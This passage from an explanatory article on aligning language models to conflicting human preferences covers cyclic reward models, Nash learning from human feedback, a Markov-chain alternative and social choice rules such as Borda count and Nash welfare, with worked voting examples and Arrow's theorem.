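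The model predicted the artificial cycles with 100% accuracy, while Bradley–Terry reward models reached 63% at best. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the best version built on the small language model Gemma 2B scored 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. The extra dimensions also make the model more flexible, so these gains don't show that the test contains cycles.

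The benefit was less clear when Zhang and colleagues used the model to train a chatbot. After three rounds of one training method, with both preference models based on Gemma 2B, the chatbot won 45.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, versus 42.1% with Bradley–Terry. But its answers were 17% longer. After a correction for length, its win rate was 36.1%, versus 40.0% with Bradley–Terry.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that this geometry cannot represent some preferences. Suppose a fourth response, D, beats all three members of the cycle. In a single plane, A, B and C would all have to be less than half a turn ahead of D, which is impossible because they are spread around the whole circle. Adding planes helps with some cycles, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of planes, there is a cycle that cannot be represented along with a response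 that beats all its members.

Their solution is to add an ordinary reward to the score:

$$s(i \succ j) = \underbrace{r_i - r_j}_{\text{ranking}} + \underbrace{x_i y_j - y_i x_j}_{\text{cycle}}$$

In the example, if all four points are equally far from the centre, the cyclic part can't exceed 0.8, so giving D a reward 1 higher than the others is enough.

On the harder RewardBench 2, this model scored 57.6% with Gemma 2B and 71.0% with Llama 3.1 8B, beating the best alternative by 1.23 and 0.85 points. These gains are small, given that a minor design change, removing a constraint from one of the Llama versions, raised its score by 0.58 points.

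The two parts also don't separate completely. The theory requires the points to average to zero, but in one trained model their average was (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may contain some of the ranking, so its size can't be used to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

### Answering a cycle with a mixture

A pairwise model can represent a cycle, but a chatbot still has to give an answer. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, treats training as a game between two policies. Each tries to give responses that people prefer to the other's. The solution is the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

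$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In the cycle of two-thirds majorities, a policy that always answers A loses two thirds of the time to one that always answers C. A policy that gives each response a third of the time can't be beaten. Against it, any single response meets itself, a response it beats and a response that beats it equally often, so it wins

$$\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac12$$

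If the policy doesn't give answers A, B and C equally often, an opponent can win more than half the time. For example, if the policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, an opponent that always answers C wins 54% of the time.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses are exactly tied, the solution mixes responses only when no response beats every other in a majority vote. If one does, the policy always gives that response. They present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when the majorities form a cycle. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of customers prefer other content, so the chatbot would never mention the grant. A KL penalty would soften this by keeping the policy close to its starting point.

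When each annotator provides one anonymous comparison, every method can lose some average value. Halpern and colleagues report that when people choose decisively, Nash learning's worst-case loss is about as small as any method can achieve, while choosing the response with the highest fitted reward can lose about twice as much or more.

A mixture can still leave everyone dissatisfied. In Condorcet's example, each person gets their least favourite response a third of the time. Two people who ask the same medical question may also get different advice for no reason that either could accept.

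Whether a mixture is better than a compromise depends on how strongly people prefer each option. Suppose one person prefers hot coffee and another prefers iced, and each values their favorite at 1 and the other's at 0. Serving hot or iced coffee at random, with equal probability, gives each person an average of 0.5. Serving lukewarm coffee as a compromise is better if both value it at 0.6, but worse if they value it at 0.2.

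In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) argue that Nash learning is too pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. They propose starting with a response from the original model and repeatedly moving to another, with moves more likely to responses that people prefer to the current one. The long-run share of time spent on each response becomes its probability under the new policy. They prove that when preferences are nearly free of cycles, this method, Nash learning and ordinary RLHF give almost the same result, so the choice between them matters mainly when cycles are strong. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show which policy people would rather use.

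### Choosing a rule openly

These methods can give very different answers to the same votes. Take the earlier example in which 40% of people rank three responses short, medium, long, another 40% rank them medium, long, short, and 20% rank them long, short, medium:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit one reward to all the labels | Medium gets the highest reward |
| Replace the labels with majorities, then fit | All three get the same reward |
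| Nash learning, with no KL penalty | Short 60%, medium 20%, long 20% |
| Koriyama and Liang's method, from equal shares | Short 36%, medium 39%, long 25% |
| A separate reward for each group | Everyone gets their favourite |

The first two rows assume that people compare every pair equally often, and the fourth uses the log-odds of each preference. None of the results is a mistake, because each method settles the disagreement by a different rule. A developer who picks a method for technical convenience is still choosing how much each person's preferences count.

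People can disagree even about the goal. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but Halpern and colleagues point out that Nash welfare, a rule that multiplies people's values, ranks the first response higher because that response treats people more equally. With one person from each half, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3.

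*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that people's choices don't provide enough information for such a rule, because they reveal only the differences between a person's rewards. Adding 10 to all the second person's values wouldn't change any of their choices, but it would change the products to 24 and 33, and the rule would then pick the other response. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem. A developer could still use Nash welfare by first putting everyone's values on a common scale, such as 0 to 1, but choosing that scale is another decision about how to compare people.

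This gives developers a good reason to write the rule down before training. Otherwise, the rule is usually a version of the Borda count that nobody deliberately chose, and its result changes with the mix of responses in the dataset. If developers state the rule, other people can try it on examples like the one above, see who loses, and argue for a different one. Halpern and colleagues make a similar case for social choice theory, which provides precise terms for comparing such rules. Replacing votes with written principles doesn't avoid the problem, because people also disagree about the principles and how to apply them.

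No rule will satisfy everyone's idea of fairness. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet three reasonable conditions at once: respecting unanimous preferences, ranking each pair of options without regard to the others, and not making one person a dictator.

The rule also has to specify whose preferences it covers. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of the company's customers came from high-income families, so even a carefully chosen voting rule would have favoured them. The company could instead have given more weight to low-income students, or decided that financial aid information shouldn't depend on a vote.
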